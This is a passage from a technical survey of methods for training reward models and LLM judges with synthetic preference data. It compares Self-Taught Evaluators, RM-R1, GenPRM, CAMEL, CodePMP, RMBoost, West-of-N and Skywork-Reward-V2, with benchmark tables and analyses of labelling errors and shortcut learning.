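Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained a judge without human labels. They took 20,582 human-written prompts and gave each one a good and a bad answer, so they knew the right verdict in advance. The current judge wrote 15 assessments of each pair. The team kept one at random from those with the right verdict, and dropped the pair if there were none. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open Meta model, on the remaining assessments and used the result as the judge for the next round.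 The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Model | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 58.9 | 78.5 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 82.6 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 83.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 81.0 |
| Same method with human-labelled pairs | 85.6 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| Scalar model with the same human-labelled pairs | 88.8 | 80.3 | 90.7 |

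Little of the large overall gain is in reasoning, even though a model had selected the prompts because they called for reasoning. Reasoning accuracy peaked in the third round and ended 2.5 points above where it started. Human-labelled pairs gave better results on reasoning, and the scalar model did best.

The filter checks only the verdict, and the judge gets 15 attempts at each pair. A judge that guesses at random will be right at least once more than 99.9% of the time, and even one that picks the wrong answer nine times out of ten will be right at least once 79% of the time. The filter therefore keeps most of the pairs that the judge can't assess reliably, each with an assessment that reached the right verdict by luck.

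Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, avoid this by starting from the label. They trained a separate model on 40,500 pairs for which people had written explanations. Given a task, two answers and the label, it writes a justification for that label. They sample several justifications z for each pair and keep the one with the highest value of

score = −ln P(z | s, l) / ln P(z)

Suppose a specific justification has a log probability of −100 given the pair and its label, and −200 without them. Its score is −0.5. A stock phrase such as "A is clearer and more complete" might have log probabilities of −60 and −75, which give a score of −0.8. The specific justification scores higher because its wording depends more on the pair. The rule penalizes generic text but doesn't check whether the justification is true. If the label is wrong, the model will write a justification for the worse answer.

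They used this model to add justifications to a million labelled pairs and trained the first version of GRAM-R² on the result. Three further rounds each added 500,000 unlabelled pairs. GRAM-R² labelled them by majority vote, a filter removed low-confidence labels, and the separate model wrote the justifications. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama-3.1-8B. In RM-Bench, the wrong answer often differs only subtly from the right one.

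| Model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench mathematics | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, same labelled pairs | 76.0 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Generative, same labelled pairs | 79.2 | 81.1 | 76.9 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 89.8 | 81.0 |

GRAM-R² also had 1.5 million extra pairs, so its lead doesn't come from the justifications alone. The choice of labelled pairs also seems to matter a great deal, since the scalar model here scored about 12 points higher on JudgeBench than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier scalar model of the same size.

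Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning* that synthetic reasoning can also go wrong partway through. Their method, SyncPL, arranges model-written criteria in a tree where each path is one line of reasoning. It uses rules and extra sampling to assign each path a reward, so training can favour one line of reasoning over another without human labels.

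### Rewarding the verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model through a short period of imitation, followed by reinforcement learning. A stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first writes assessments of about 8,700 pairs after seeing their labels, and the reward model learns to imitate these assessments. The second stage uses labelled pairs without assessments. The reward model writes its own and receives a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

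Following the prompt, the model first decides whether the task is chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution.

For each pair, the model writes a group of assessments, and training compares each assessment's reward with the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.5, and training makes those six more likely and the other two less likely. If all eight agree, the pair has no effect on training. Every word of an assessment gets the same credit, so a false statement in an assessment with the right verdict also becomes more likely.

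With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting model, Chen and colleagues measured each part's contribution on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| With criteria and the model's own solutions | 90.1 | 94.2 |
| With the choice between chat and reasoning | 90.8 | 96.3 |
| With imitation first (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 95.2 |

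Most of the gain on reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and the imitation stage slightly lowered the reasoning score. Chen and colleagues trained the same starting model on the full data to output only the verdict. This version averaged 77.4 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RMB, compared with 81.2 for RM-R1. The gap was half a point on RewardBench, almost four points on RM-Bench and seven on RMB.

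*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with known verdicts. It then rewards judges for correct verdicts in a way that also reduces position bias. The trained judges learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck their initial assessments. According to the 2026 version of the paper, the 32-billion-parameter judge, trained only on synthetic data, beat o3 and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

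DeepSeek trained its 27-billion-parameter reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, first on filtered assessments and then with reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the model scored 84.5 on RewardBench and 67.0 on RMB after the first stage, and 86.0 and 69.0 after the second.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed assessment. They used pairs from HelpSteer3, for which people had explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's criticisms with the human ones. The assessment was flawed in 26.10% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a small version of RM-R1. These figures may be somewhat too high, because an assessment could count as flawed for making a valid point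 the human labeller missed.

They found that models solving MATH-500 problems hardly ever reached a right answer through faulty reasoning, and explain that a verdict with two possible values is much easier to guess than a numerical answer. The difference between judging and solving is smaller on harder mathematics, such as the Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, where faulty steps often lead to right answers.

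Rewarding a model only for its verdict can make its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into lists of separate reasons and measured what share of them a model also gave. The share fell from 25.1% to 21.1% after training on verdicts alone. The proportion of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. The model also made more vague claims, such as "the code has a logical error", without saying where the error was. Finding the error takes more work and earns no extra reward if the verdict would have been right without it.

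Their remedy multiplies the verdict's reward, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict gets no reward whatever the reasons. Suppose a person gave four reasons, and the first and third reasons on the model's list match two of them. The precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. The reward is therefore highest when the model lists the important reasons first.

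After this training, the model gave 37.2% of the human reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. A 30-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. It judged 40 of the 42 coding pairs correctly instead of 32. Rewarding the reasons alone made the model give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning, so both parts of the reward are necessary.

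The method still depends on human explanations, which are expensive. Asking another model whether an assessment is correct isn't a good substitute. On 49 assessments that Wang, Wang and colleagues checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time without the human explanation and more than 90% of the time with it in the best set-ups. GPT-5-mini was right only 49% of the time without it. The researchers train a second reward model on the pairs that have human explanations to predict the score for the judge's reasons, then apply it to pairs without them. They keep updating this model as the judge's writing changes, and report results similar to training with human explanations throughout.

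### Checking each step with reasoning and code

A process reward model can also write out its reasoning before it scores a step. GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an analysis of each step and a short Python program to check it. It then runs the program, reads the output and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The step's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

Running code helps only if the model chooses the right thing to test. In the dice problem, a program could list all 36 rolls and confirm that four of them add up to 9. The same list could expose the error in solution 5, because it would show that there are eleven possible totals and that they aren't equally likely. A program that only checked that one divided by nine is 1/9 would miss that error.

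Zhao and colleagues drew their training data from 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Like Sun and colleagues, they labelled steps by a ratio of rollout success rates, but they divided the rate after each step by the rate just before it, not by the rate from the problem alone. They counted a step as correct if the ratio was at least 0.8. QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs. A consensus filter like the Qwen team's then removed about 51% of the candidates, leaving 23,000 examples.

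That is less than a tenth of the 264,000 examples in the version of PRM800K used by the Qwen team, but the labels took a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and used 32 to 128 rollouts per step, compared with eight in Math-Shepherd.

The seven-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Averaging eight assessments per step raised its score to 80.5, above the 78.3 of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The next table shows which parts of the method mattered. Every version that writes assessments uses eight per step.

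| What the model writes before its verdict | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| A program, with its output | 69.6 |
| An analysis | 78.8 |
| Both | 80.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. In the model trained on both analyses and programs, running the program added only 0.6 points over writing it without running it. QwQ-32B scores 83.7, more than any version of GenPRM, including the one with 32 billion parameters. The small training set was therefore enough to pass on much of QwQ-32B's skill at checking, which is easier than teaching that skill from labels alone.

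### Spending more computation on judging

A scalar reward model uses a fixed amount of compute per answer, whereas a generative one can use more by writing longer reasoning or taking more votes. When Chen and colleagues raised a 14-billion-parameter model's length limit for both training and use, in steps from 512 to 8,192 tokens, its average accuracy rose.

Voting helps much more when models judge individual steps than when they judge whole answers. Eight assessments per step improved GenPRM by 5.3 points, while 16 votes improved the 8B version of GRAM-R² by 0.4 points on RM-Bench, and 32 votes improved the Self-Taught Evaluator by 0.4 points on RewardBench. One likely reason is that misjudging a single step can make the result for the whole solution wrong on ProcessBench. A model that judges each step correctly 97% of the time judges all ten steps of a solution correctly 74% of the time,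 and this rises to 86% if its accuracy per step is 98.5%.

On a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that extra assessments from GenPRM were worthwhile only with a large compute budget. With a small one, sampling more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better. Judging in pairs adds more computation, since finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons. A 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model writes about 1,000 tokens per comparison, or about 15,000 tokens for one task.

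Several methods from 2026 therefore reason only about uncertain cases. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, have a 14-billion-parameter model give an immediate verdict, A or B, and calculate its confidence as

c = |ln P(A) − ln P(B)|

If c is at least 5, the model keeps its first verdict. That requires one verdict to be at least about 148 times as probable as the other, or a probability of at least 99.3%. Otherwise, the model writes a short reflection and a final verdict. In training, each pair appears twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B, so the model can't earn its reward by always repeating the first verdict.

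Across RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, CAMEL averaged 76.8 with immediate verdicts, 81.1 when it reflected only on uncertain pairs, and 82.9 when it always reflected. The often-quoted 82.9 therefore comes from the version that saves no computation. Forcing the first verdict seems to matter less than the paper suggests, because a model trained without it averaged 82.7 when it always reflected.

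In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by sampling several short answers. If at least 80% agree, their model accepts the majority answer, which happens for about 58% of the samples in their benchmarks. Otherwise, it writes several longer assessments, and a small scoring model picks the best. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also combines quick and slow judging in one model. It describes another method that sends uncertain pairs to a stronger outside judge within a fixed budget.

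None of these tests of confidence catches a confident mistake, because a judge that is sure of a wrong verdict never stops to reconsider.

### Where scalar models still lead

The best scalar models remain competitive and lead on RewardBench. The scores below come from several papers. The papers on GRAM-R² and the model rewarded for its reasons don't report RewardBench scores.

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
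|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| CAMEL, always reflecting, 14B | Generative | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 |
| GRAM-R², 8B | Generative | – | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, rewarded for reasons | Generative | – | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) averages 83.2, slightly more than CAMEL's 82.9, although it is smaller and writes no reasoning before scoring. The only Skywork models in CAMEL's comparison are older ones, which is why it could claim a lead of 3.2 points over the best earlier reward model.

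Part of the disagreement comes from the benchmarks. Many RewardBench pairs are so easy to judge that reasoning adds little. Making CAMEL reflect on every pair raised its score by 2.3 points on RewardBench and by 9.4 on RM-Bench, where the mistakes are subtler. Reasoning is particularly helpful for mathematics and code. A 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs and 74.1% on its code pairs, compared with 60.6% and 54.5% for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

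Training data matters at least as much as whether a model writes out its reasoning. Skywork's developers focused on collecting and cleaning preference pairs, and their scalar model caught up with most generative ones. Few studies train both kinds of model on the same pairs. *GRAM-R²* does, and its generative model beat the scalar one by 3.2 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench, much less than the gaps between models trained on different data. Test conditions also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues report 79.1 on RM-Bench for their Qwen-based 32B model, while Zhu, Xu and colleagues report 73.1 for the same model.

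The form of the output also matters, especially for ranking programs. Written marks from 1 to 5 are often too coarse to separate two programs, which is why CodeJudgeBench found many ties. A scalar score can record much smaller differences, and Themis-RM, the code reward model with five criteria, uses one. A generative model can avoid ties by comparing programs directly, but judging in pairs takes more compute.

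## Pairs whose order is known from how they were made

Most of the methods so far start with two answers and then judge which is better. The alternative is to produce the answers so that one should be better, which makes judging unnecessary. For the median task, a model could write a correct function A, then make B by copying A without the averaging step. CodeScaler's mismatched programs and Themis's inserted bugs are small-scale examples of this approach.

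The labels take almost no work to produce, but the answer meant to be better may not be better in every pair. The two answers may also differ in some way unrelated to quality, such as length or style, and a reward model can learn that difference instead.

### A stronger model and a weaker one

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CodePMP*, used model size to label each pair. They collected code from GitHub and had a language model describe what each piece does. Two DeepSeek-Coder models then wrote a program for each description. They labeled the program from the 6.7-billion-parameter model as chosen and the one from the 1.3-billion-parameter model as rejected. The dataset covers 28 million files and 19 billion tokens.

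They trained the reward models on these pairs in an extra round before the usual training on smaller, labelled sets. The loss for this round adds the Bradley-Terry loss to the ordinary loss for predicting the chosen program's text. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the extra round raised accuracy on held-out mathematics pairs from 87.8% to 92.7%. With 500 labelled examples, a model that had the extra round matched one trained on 40,000 without it. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

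| Problems | Model writing the answers | Samples | Without the extra round | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 4 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 256 | 61.4 | 69.0 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8 | 68.9 | 76.8 |
| HumanEval | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 256 | 67.1 | 72.0 |

A single HumanEval sample is correct 71.3% of the time, so without the extra round, selection did worse than taking one sample. The extra round reduced the decline at 256 samples but didn't prevent it.

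Some of the gain could come from training on more code. To check, Yu and colleagues trained a smaller reward model with each part of the loss alone. On MATH with 256 samples, it scored 37.2% with text prediction alone, 36.2% with the preference loss alone and 41.0% with both, so the order of the pairs does contribute to the gain.

Ranking the stronger model's program above the weaker model's sometimes puts the wrong program first. Suppose the stronger model solves 70% of tasks, the weaker one solves 50%, and their successes are independent. The chosen program is right and the rejected one wrong in 35% of pairs, and the reverse is true in 15%. The other 50% are uninformative because both programs are right or both are wrong. In practice, both models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, which makes reversals rarer and uninformative pairs more common.

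Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the order of their pairs, and it agreed with 75.12% of their labels, compared with 71.56% of the labels in CodeUltraFeedback, which cost more to make. GPT-4o is an unreliable judge of code, so the remaining quarter of their pairs includes both wrong labels and mistakes by GPT-4o. For tasks with tests, running the programs would show which are which, but Yu and colleagues left that for later.

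Preference labels based on model size can be useful even when they are noisy. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from a related release. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the pairs. In a larger experiment, they trained an 8B model to prefer a 3B model's answers to a 1.5B model's, and it matched Tülu 3, an open model whose recipe used much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels.

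Another of their experiments shows how training can amplify an irrelevant difference. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After they trained it on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81.1. Training rewarded the difference between the two answers, so the model went far beyond the three headings in the chosen answers. If a weaker coding model writes fewer comments, a reward model could similarly learn to favour comments.

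Yu and colleagues ruled out length as the simplest shortcut, since their chosen and rejected programs average 194.5 and 189.9 tokens. Style is harder to equalize than length. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made safety pairs with GPT-4o's answers as chosen and the trained model's own as rejected. A linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected answers by a wide margin, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed between data recipes, but models trained on these pairs were much easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on their own answers, ranked by a reward model.

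That result concerns safety, and GPT-4o differs more from a small open model than two DeepSeek-Coder models do from each other. Reward models respond to authorship in general, though usually weakly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested favoured or penalized particular models' styles. These preferences accounted for about 1% of the variation in their rankings on average and 4% to 16% for individual models.

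### An error inserted into a correct answer

A pair can be made by taking an answer that has passed a check and introducing an error. Both answers then come from one author, which removes much of the difference in style. In a program, a rule can delete a line or swap one comparison operator for another, or a model can add a subtle bug. In a mathematical solution, a model can alter a single step, so that "four of the rolls add up to 9" becomes "three of the rolls add up to 9". Because the location of the error is known, the edit also provides a step label without any rollouts.

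The order is meaningless when the change has no effect. For example, if a median function uses its own sorting code, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in a comparison may leave every output the same. Running the tests on both versions and dropping any pair whose altered copy still passes removes these harmless changes. But many faulty programs also pass weak tests, so this filter removes some of the subtlest bugs too.

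The edit can also make the solution inconsistent. If the altered dice solution counts three rolls but still ends with 4/36, a reward model can detect the error from the mismatch between the two lines, without working out how many rolls add up to 9. A language model could instead continue the solution from the altered step, so that the error carries through to the final answer. That continuation needs checking too, since it may correct the error.

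Always using the untouched original as the chosen answer also gives the reward model a clue to the label. If a person wrote the original and a model made the edited copy, the reward model can identify the chosen answer by spotting the editing model's wording in the other one. One remedy is to have the editing model reword the original without changing its meaning. Another is to start half of the pairs from a faulty answer and have the editing model fix it, so that the edited version is sometimes the better one.

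A dataset's developers can test for such marks before any large training run. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of constructed pairs about personal preferences, did so in two ways. It trained simple classifiers on style features alone, and none identified the chosen answer more than 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also paraphrased the answers and found that reward models' preferences persisted. A score of 65% means that style still gives some clue to the chosen answer, but far too little to explain a reward model that is right 90% of the time. The same tests would suit programs with inserted bugs.

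Even correctly labelled pairs may train a reward model to detect the wrong errors if the inserted errors are unlike the ones models make. An inserted error might be a swapped sign, but models often fail by choosing an algorithm that is too slow or by misreading the question. CodeScaler avoids this problem by taking its faulty programs from a model's own attempts.

### A second answer written to be better or worse

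RMBoost applies the same idea to qualities other than correctness. A model writes a first answer, and the method sets in advance whether the second should be better or worse. The model then receives the task, the first answer, the intended order and a list of aspects. For question answering, the aspects are relevance and coherence, factual accuracy, and completeness. The model selects a few of them and writes a second answer that is better or worse in those respects.

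Shen and colleagues compared this with labels from a model judge and with RLCD, an earlier method that uses one prompt to request a good answer and another to request a bad one. The table shows the accuracy of a small reward model, Gemini-Nano-1, on each dataset's original test labels. Those labels came from people for the questions and summaries, and from GPT-4 for the general requests.

| Training pairs | Questions | General requests | Summaries |
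|---|---|---|---|
| Original labelled pairs | 63.67 | 79.69 | 74.61 |
| Model judge | 56.25 | 62.89 | 68.75 |
| RLCD | 60.16 | 73.44 | 70.70 |
| RMBoost | 61.33 | 74.61 | 71.48 |
| Original pairs and RMBoost | 67.97 | 90.23 | 77.34 |

RMBoost's lead over RLCD is small, and with the larger Gemini-Nano-2, RLCD did slightly better on all three tasks when the reward model trained only on synthetic pairs. Both clearly beat the model judge. Neither matched the original labels in the table, so RMBoost worked best as a supplement to them. Too many RMBoost pairs can lower accuracy, as a mixture with seven synthetic pairs for every original one did in a pilot on the question data.

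Shen and colleagues describe the choice between judging and constructing pairs as a trade between wrong labels and unnatural answers. They measure the second problem with a ratio:

β = P(second answer | task, first answer, intended order, instructions) / P(second answer | task)

If the instructions make an answer ten times as likely as normal, β is 10, and training gives that kind of answer ten times its natural weight. A β of 1 means no distortion. RMBoost's median β was closer to 1 than RLCD's.

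A model judge also checked the intended order. It disagreed with about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but with fewer than 5% of RLCD's, probably because RMBoost changes several aspects at once, and an answer that becomes more complete but less accurate may not be better overall. Keeping the disputed pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.6 points on questions and 1.2 on general requests, and made no difference on summaries. Either many of the disputed labels were right, or the wrong ones did little harm.

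One variation of RMBoost is similar to inserting errors, since it takes a trusted answer from the dataset as the chosen one and has the model write a worse version. Accuracy rose to 68.75% on questions and 79.30% on summaries, but fell to 89.45% on general requests. The variation also saves tokens because the model doesn't have to write the first answer, which matters because RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD. With GPT-4 at 2024 prices, standard RMBoost cost $41 for the question dataset and $149 for the summaries.

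A reward model could learn to favour length instead of quality, since the better answers tended to be longer with both RMBoost and RLCD. On the question data, RMBoost's length ratios were closer than RLCD's to those of the original labelled pairs. None of the experiments used code or mathematics, where a model asked to make a solution "less rigorous" might leave it valid.

### The best and worst of many samples

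A model asked to write badly may make mistakes it would never make otherwise. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sampling 64 ordinary answers to each task and keeping only the best and the worst. An existing preference model, trained on labelled pairs, picks these two in a knockout tournament. A new reward model is then trained on an equal mixture of the original pairs and the new ones.

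This does involve judging, but the judge only has to tell the best of 64 answers from the worst. It may rarely confuse those even if it often misorders two average answers. The table shows results for summaries, starting from half of the human-labelled data. A separate model judged how often the summary the new reward model chose from 64 beat an ordinary one.

| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy on human pairs | Win rate of best-of-64 |
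|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| Two random samples | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| The best sample and a random one | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| The best and worst samples | 72.5 | 90.4 |

Labelling random pairs made the new model slightly worse, because it learned the first model's mistakes. Using the extremes helped about as much as, or more than, adding the other half of the human data. The gains were smaller on datasets where the first model was less accurate.

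If the first model's estimated probability for every possible pair is within ε of the true one, and there are enough samples, the method guarantees that the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% for ε = 0.1. Because ε must cover every pair, it is large for a model that is usually accurate but badly overrates one strange kind of answer. More samples also make it more likely that such an answer will turn up and win the tournament.

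Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 samples. Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, rose with the number of samples. But reward models for code and mathematics have sometimes selected worse answers from larger pools, so the result for summaries may not hold for those tasks.

Both answers come from the same model, so the new reward model can't identify the worse one by which model wrote it. But it can inherit the old reward model's biases in a stronger form. If the old reward model slightly favours long programs, the program it ranks best of 64 will often be among the longest. A test suite or an answer check would limit this, as the answer check did in AceMath's similar procedure.

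### Changing the representation instead of the text

Sampling 64 answers for one pair takes a lot of compute. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate new numerical representations of answers instead of new text. They pass each labelled answer through a language model and save the model's final internal representation, a long list of numbers called an embedding. A small network compresses each embedding to 16 numbers, adds a little random noise, and expands the result into a new embedding. Each new embedding keeps the label of the original answer, chosen or rejected. The reward model is a small network that scores embeddings directly.

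The order survives if the changes are small compared with the original difference in quality. If m is the difference between the two original scores under an ideal reward model, the difference between the new scores is, with high probability, at least

m − a · σ√d − b · ε

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of compressed dimensions, ε is the error from compressing and expanding, and a and b are constants. A clear preference can absorb some noise, but a narrow one may flip.

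The experiments started with 1,000 labelled pairs. The reward model selected from 16 answers, and a separate, well-trained reward model scored its selections. On chat data, expanding the dataset eightfold with the method raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best approach that generated new text. For summaries, the score rose from 0.78 to 1.48, compared with 1.23 when generating text. Making the new chat data took 0.2 hours on one graphics processor instead of 3.6.

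In a test with fourfold expansion, noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96. A variance of 0.001 gave 1.63 because the copies were too similar, and a variance of 1.0 gave 1.51. The training also pushes chosen and rejected embeddings apart, but pushing too hard lowered the score, probably because the pairs became too easy to distinguish.

Tao and colleagues tested only chat and summaries, and the method may work less well for code. Changing one character can break a program while barely moving its embedding, so the noise could easily be larger than the difference between the embeddings of a working program and a broken one. Nobody could check whether this had happened, because the new embeddings have no text to read or run.

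### The true continuation of a web page

Some of the methods above need a few labelled pairs to improve a reward model. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no labelled pairs, only mathematical web pages. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and treated the first 512 as the task and the remaining 1,024 as the answer. For each task, the true continuation is the chosen answer, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch are the rejected ones.

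With B passages in a batch, and s_ij as the score for continuation j after opening i, the main loss is

loss = [1 / (B(B − 1))] · Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) −ln σ(s_ii − s_ij)

The first term of the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all the pairs. A batch of 32 passages gives 992 pairs. A second term penalizes large scores, whether positive or negative.

The training data contained 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 in mathematics. The best model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 73.8 on the original RewardBench, well below the 93.7 of Skywork's 8B model.

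In best-of-N selection from up to 32 solutions to GSM8K problems, peak accuracy was 5.4 points higher than with an untrained reward model. Without the penalty on large scores, the gain was 2.8 points, and with many samples the selection was worse than choosing at random. Skywork's reward models were still better in most tests.

Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based model as the reward in reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two Llama models. The untrained reward model is the same Qwen model with a randomly initialised scoring layer.

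| Reward | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained reward model | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-text reward model | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The 3B model gained 15 points on MATH, but it gained 13 even with the untrained reward model. The web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points, which is close to the gains from Skywork's models on GSM8K and less than the gain from the best of them on MATH.

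The assumed order is probably almost always right about which continuation fits the page, but it doesn't show whether the mathematics is correct. A page with a false proof still supplies a chosen answer, and a reward model can often identify the original continuation by matching names and notation.

In one experiment, Fan and colleagues cut the text only at the ends of sentences. Their procedure then discarded many passages and left batches drawn mostly from unrelated pages, and the gain in mathematics shrank from 16.1 points to 4.6. When they allowed cuts in mid-sentence, many batches contained neighbouring passages from the same page, so the topic alone no longer identified the answer.

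The method may be most useful as preparation for ordinary training on labelled pairs. After that training, the web-text model had gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for the same base model without the web text. A model that started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama gained 13.1 points.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What can go wrong |
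|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger and weaker model | Tasks and two models of different ability | Two answers per pair | The weaker model's answer is as good or better; the reward model learns each model's style |
| Inserted error | A correct answer, and ideally a check | One edit per pair, plus the check | The change has no effect, leaves a mark, or is unlike real mistakes |
| RMBoost | Tasks, a capable model and a list of aspects | Two answers per pair, with longer prompts | Gains on one aspect offset losses on another; better answers are longer |
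| West-of-N | Tasks and an existing preference model | 64 answers and a tournament per pair | The new model inherits and strengthens the old one's biases |
| Changed embeddings | About 1,000 labelled pairs | Minutes on one graphics processor | Noise reverses close pairs, and nobody can inspect the result |
| Web text | Web pages on the subject | No writing or labelling, but the model scores every combination in a batch | The reward model learns to match topics instead of checking the reasoning |

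## Combining human labels with model labels

Synthetic labelling always leaves some wrong labels. People can catch many of them but can't check millions of pairs, so several projects use a small number of human labels to improve a much larger synthetic set. Human labels can train a reward model that then labels other pairs, as NVIDIA did with 10,000 examples for Nemotron-4. They can also serve as worked examples in a judge's prompt, or be used to check which of the judge's labels to trust. People can also label only the pairs that models are most likely to get wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* combines several of these uses and measures what the human labels added.

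### How Skywork divided the work

Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and named the collection SynPref-40M. In more than 99% of the pairs, a model had written the task, the answers or both. Coding accounts for 32.7% of the data, mathematics for 7.5% and other reasoning for 2.2%. Every pair already had a label, so the company had to decide which labels to keep. It kept 26 million pairs.

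The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a good answer needed and how to compare the two answers. Annotators then used the notes to choose the better answer. They could consult search engines and language models, and for code they had a model run the program, but the final decision had to be their own. Fewer than 20 people did this for about nine months, together producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week at $0.10 to $0.70 each, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels.

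Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones.
2. For each human-labelled pair, a search brought in similar pairs from the unchecked pool, with more for pairs that the reward model had found difficult.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

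The number of pairs that the search brings in, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the correct label:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If p is 0.7, then 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, and the pair brings in three similar ones. A misjudged pair brings in eight. Suppose that the reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right with p = 0.9 and misjudges the other 20. The 80 bring in one pair each and the 20 bring in 160, so two thirds of the new pairs resemble the fifth that the model got wrong. The search compares tasks and notes but not the answers themselves, so a new pair may contain a quite different mistake.

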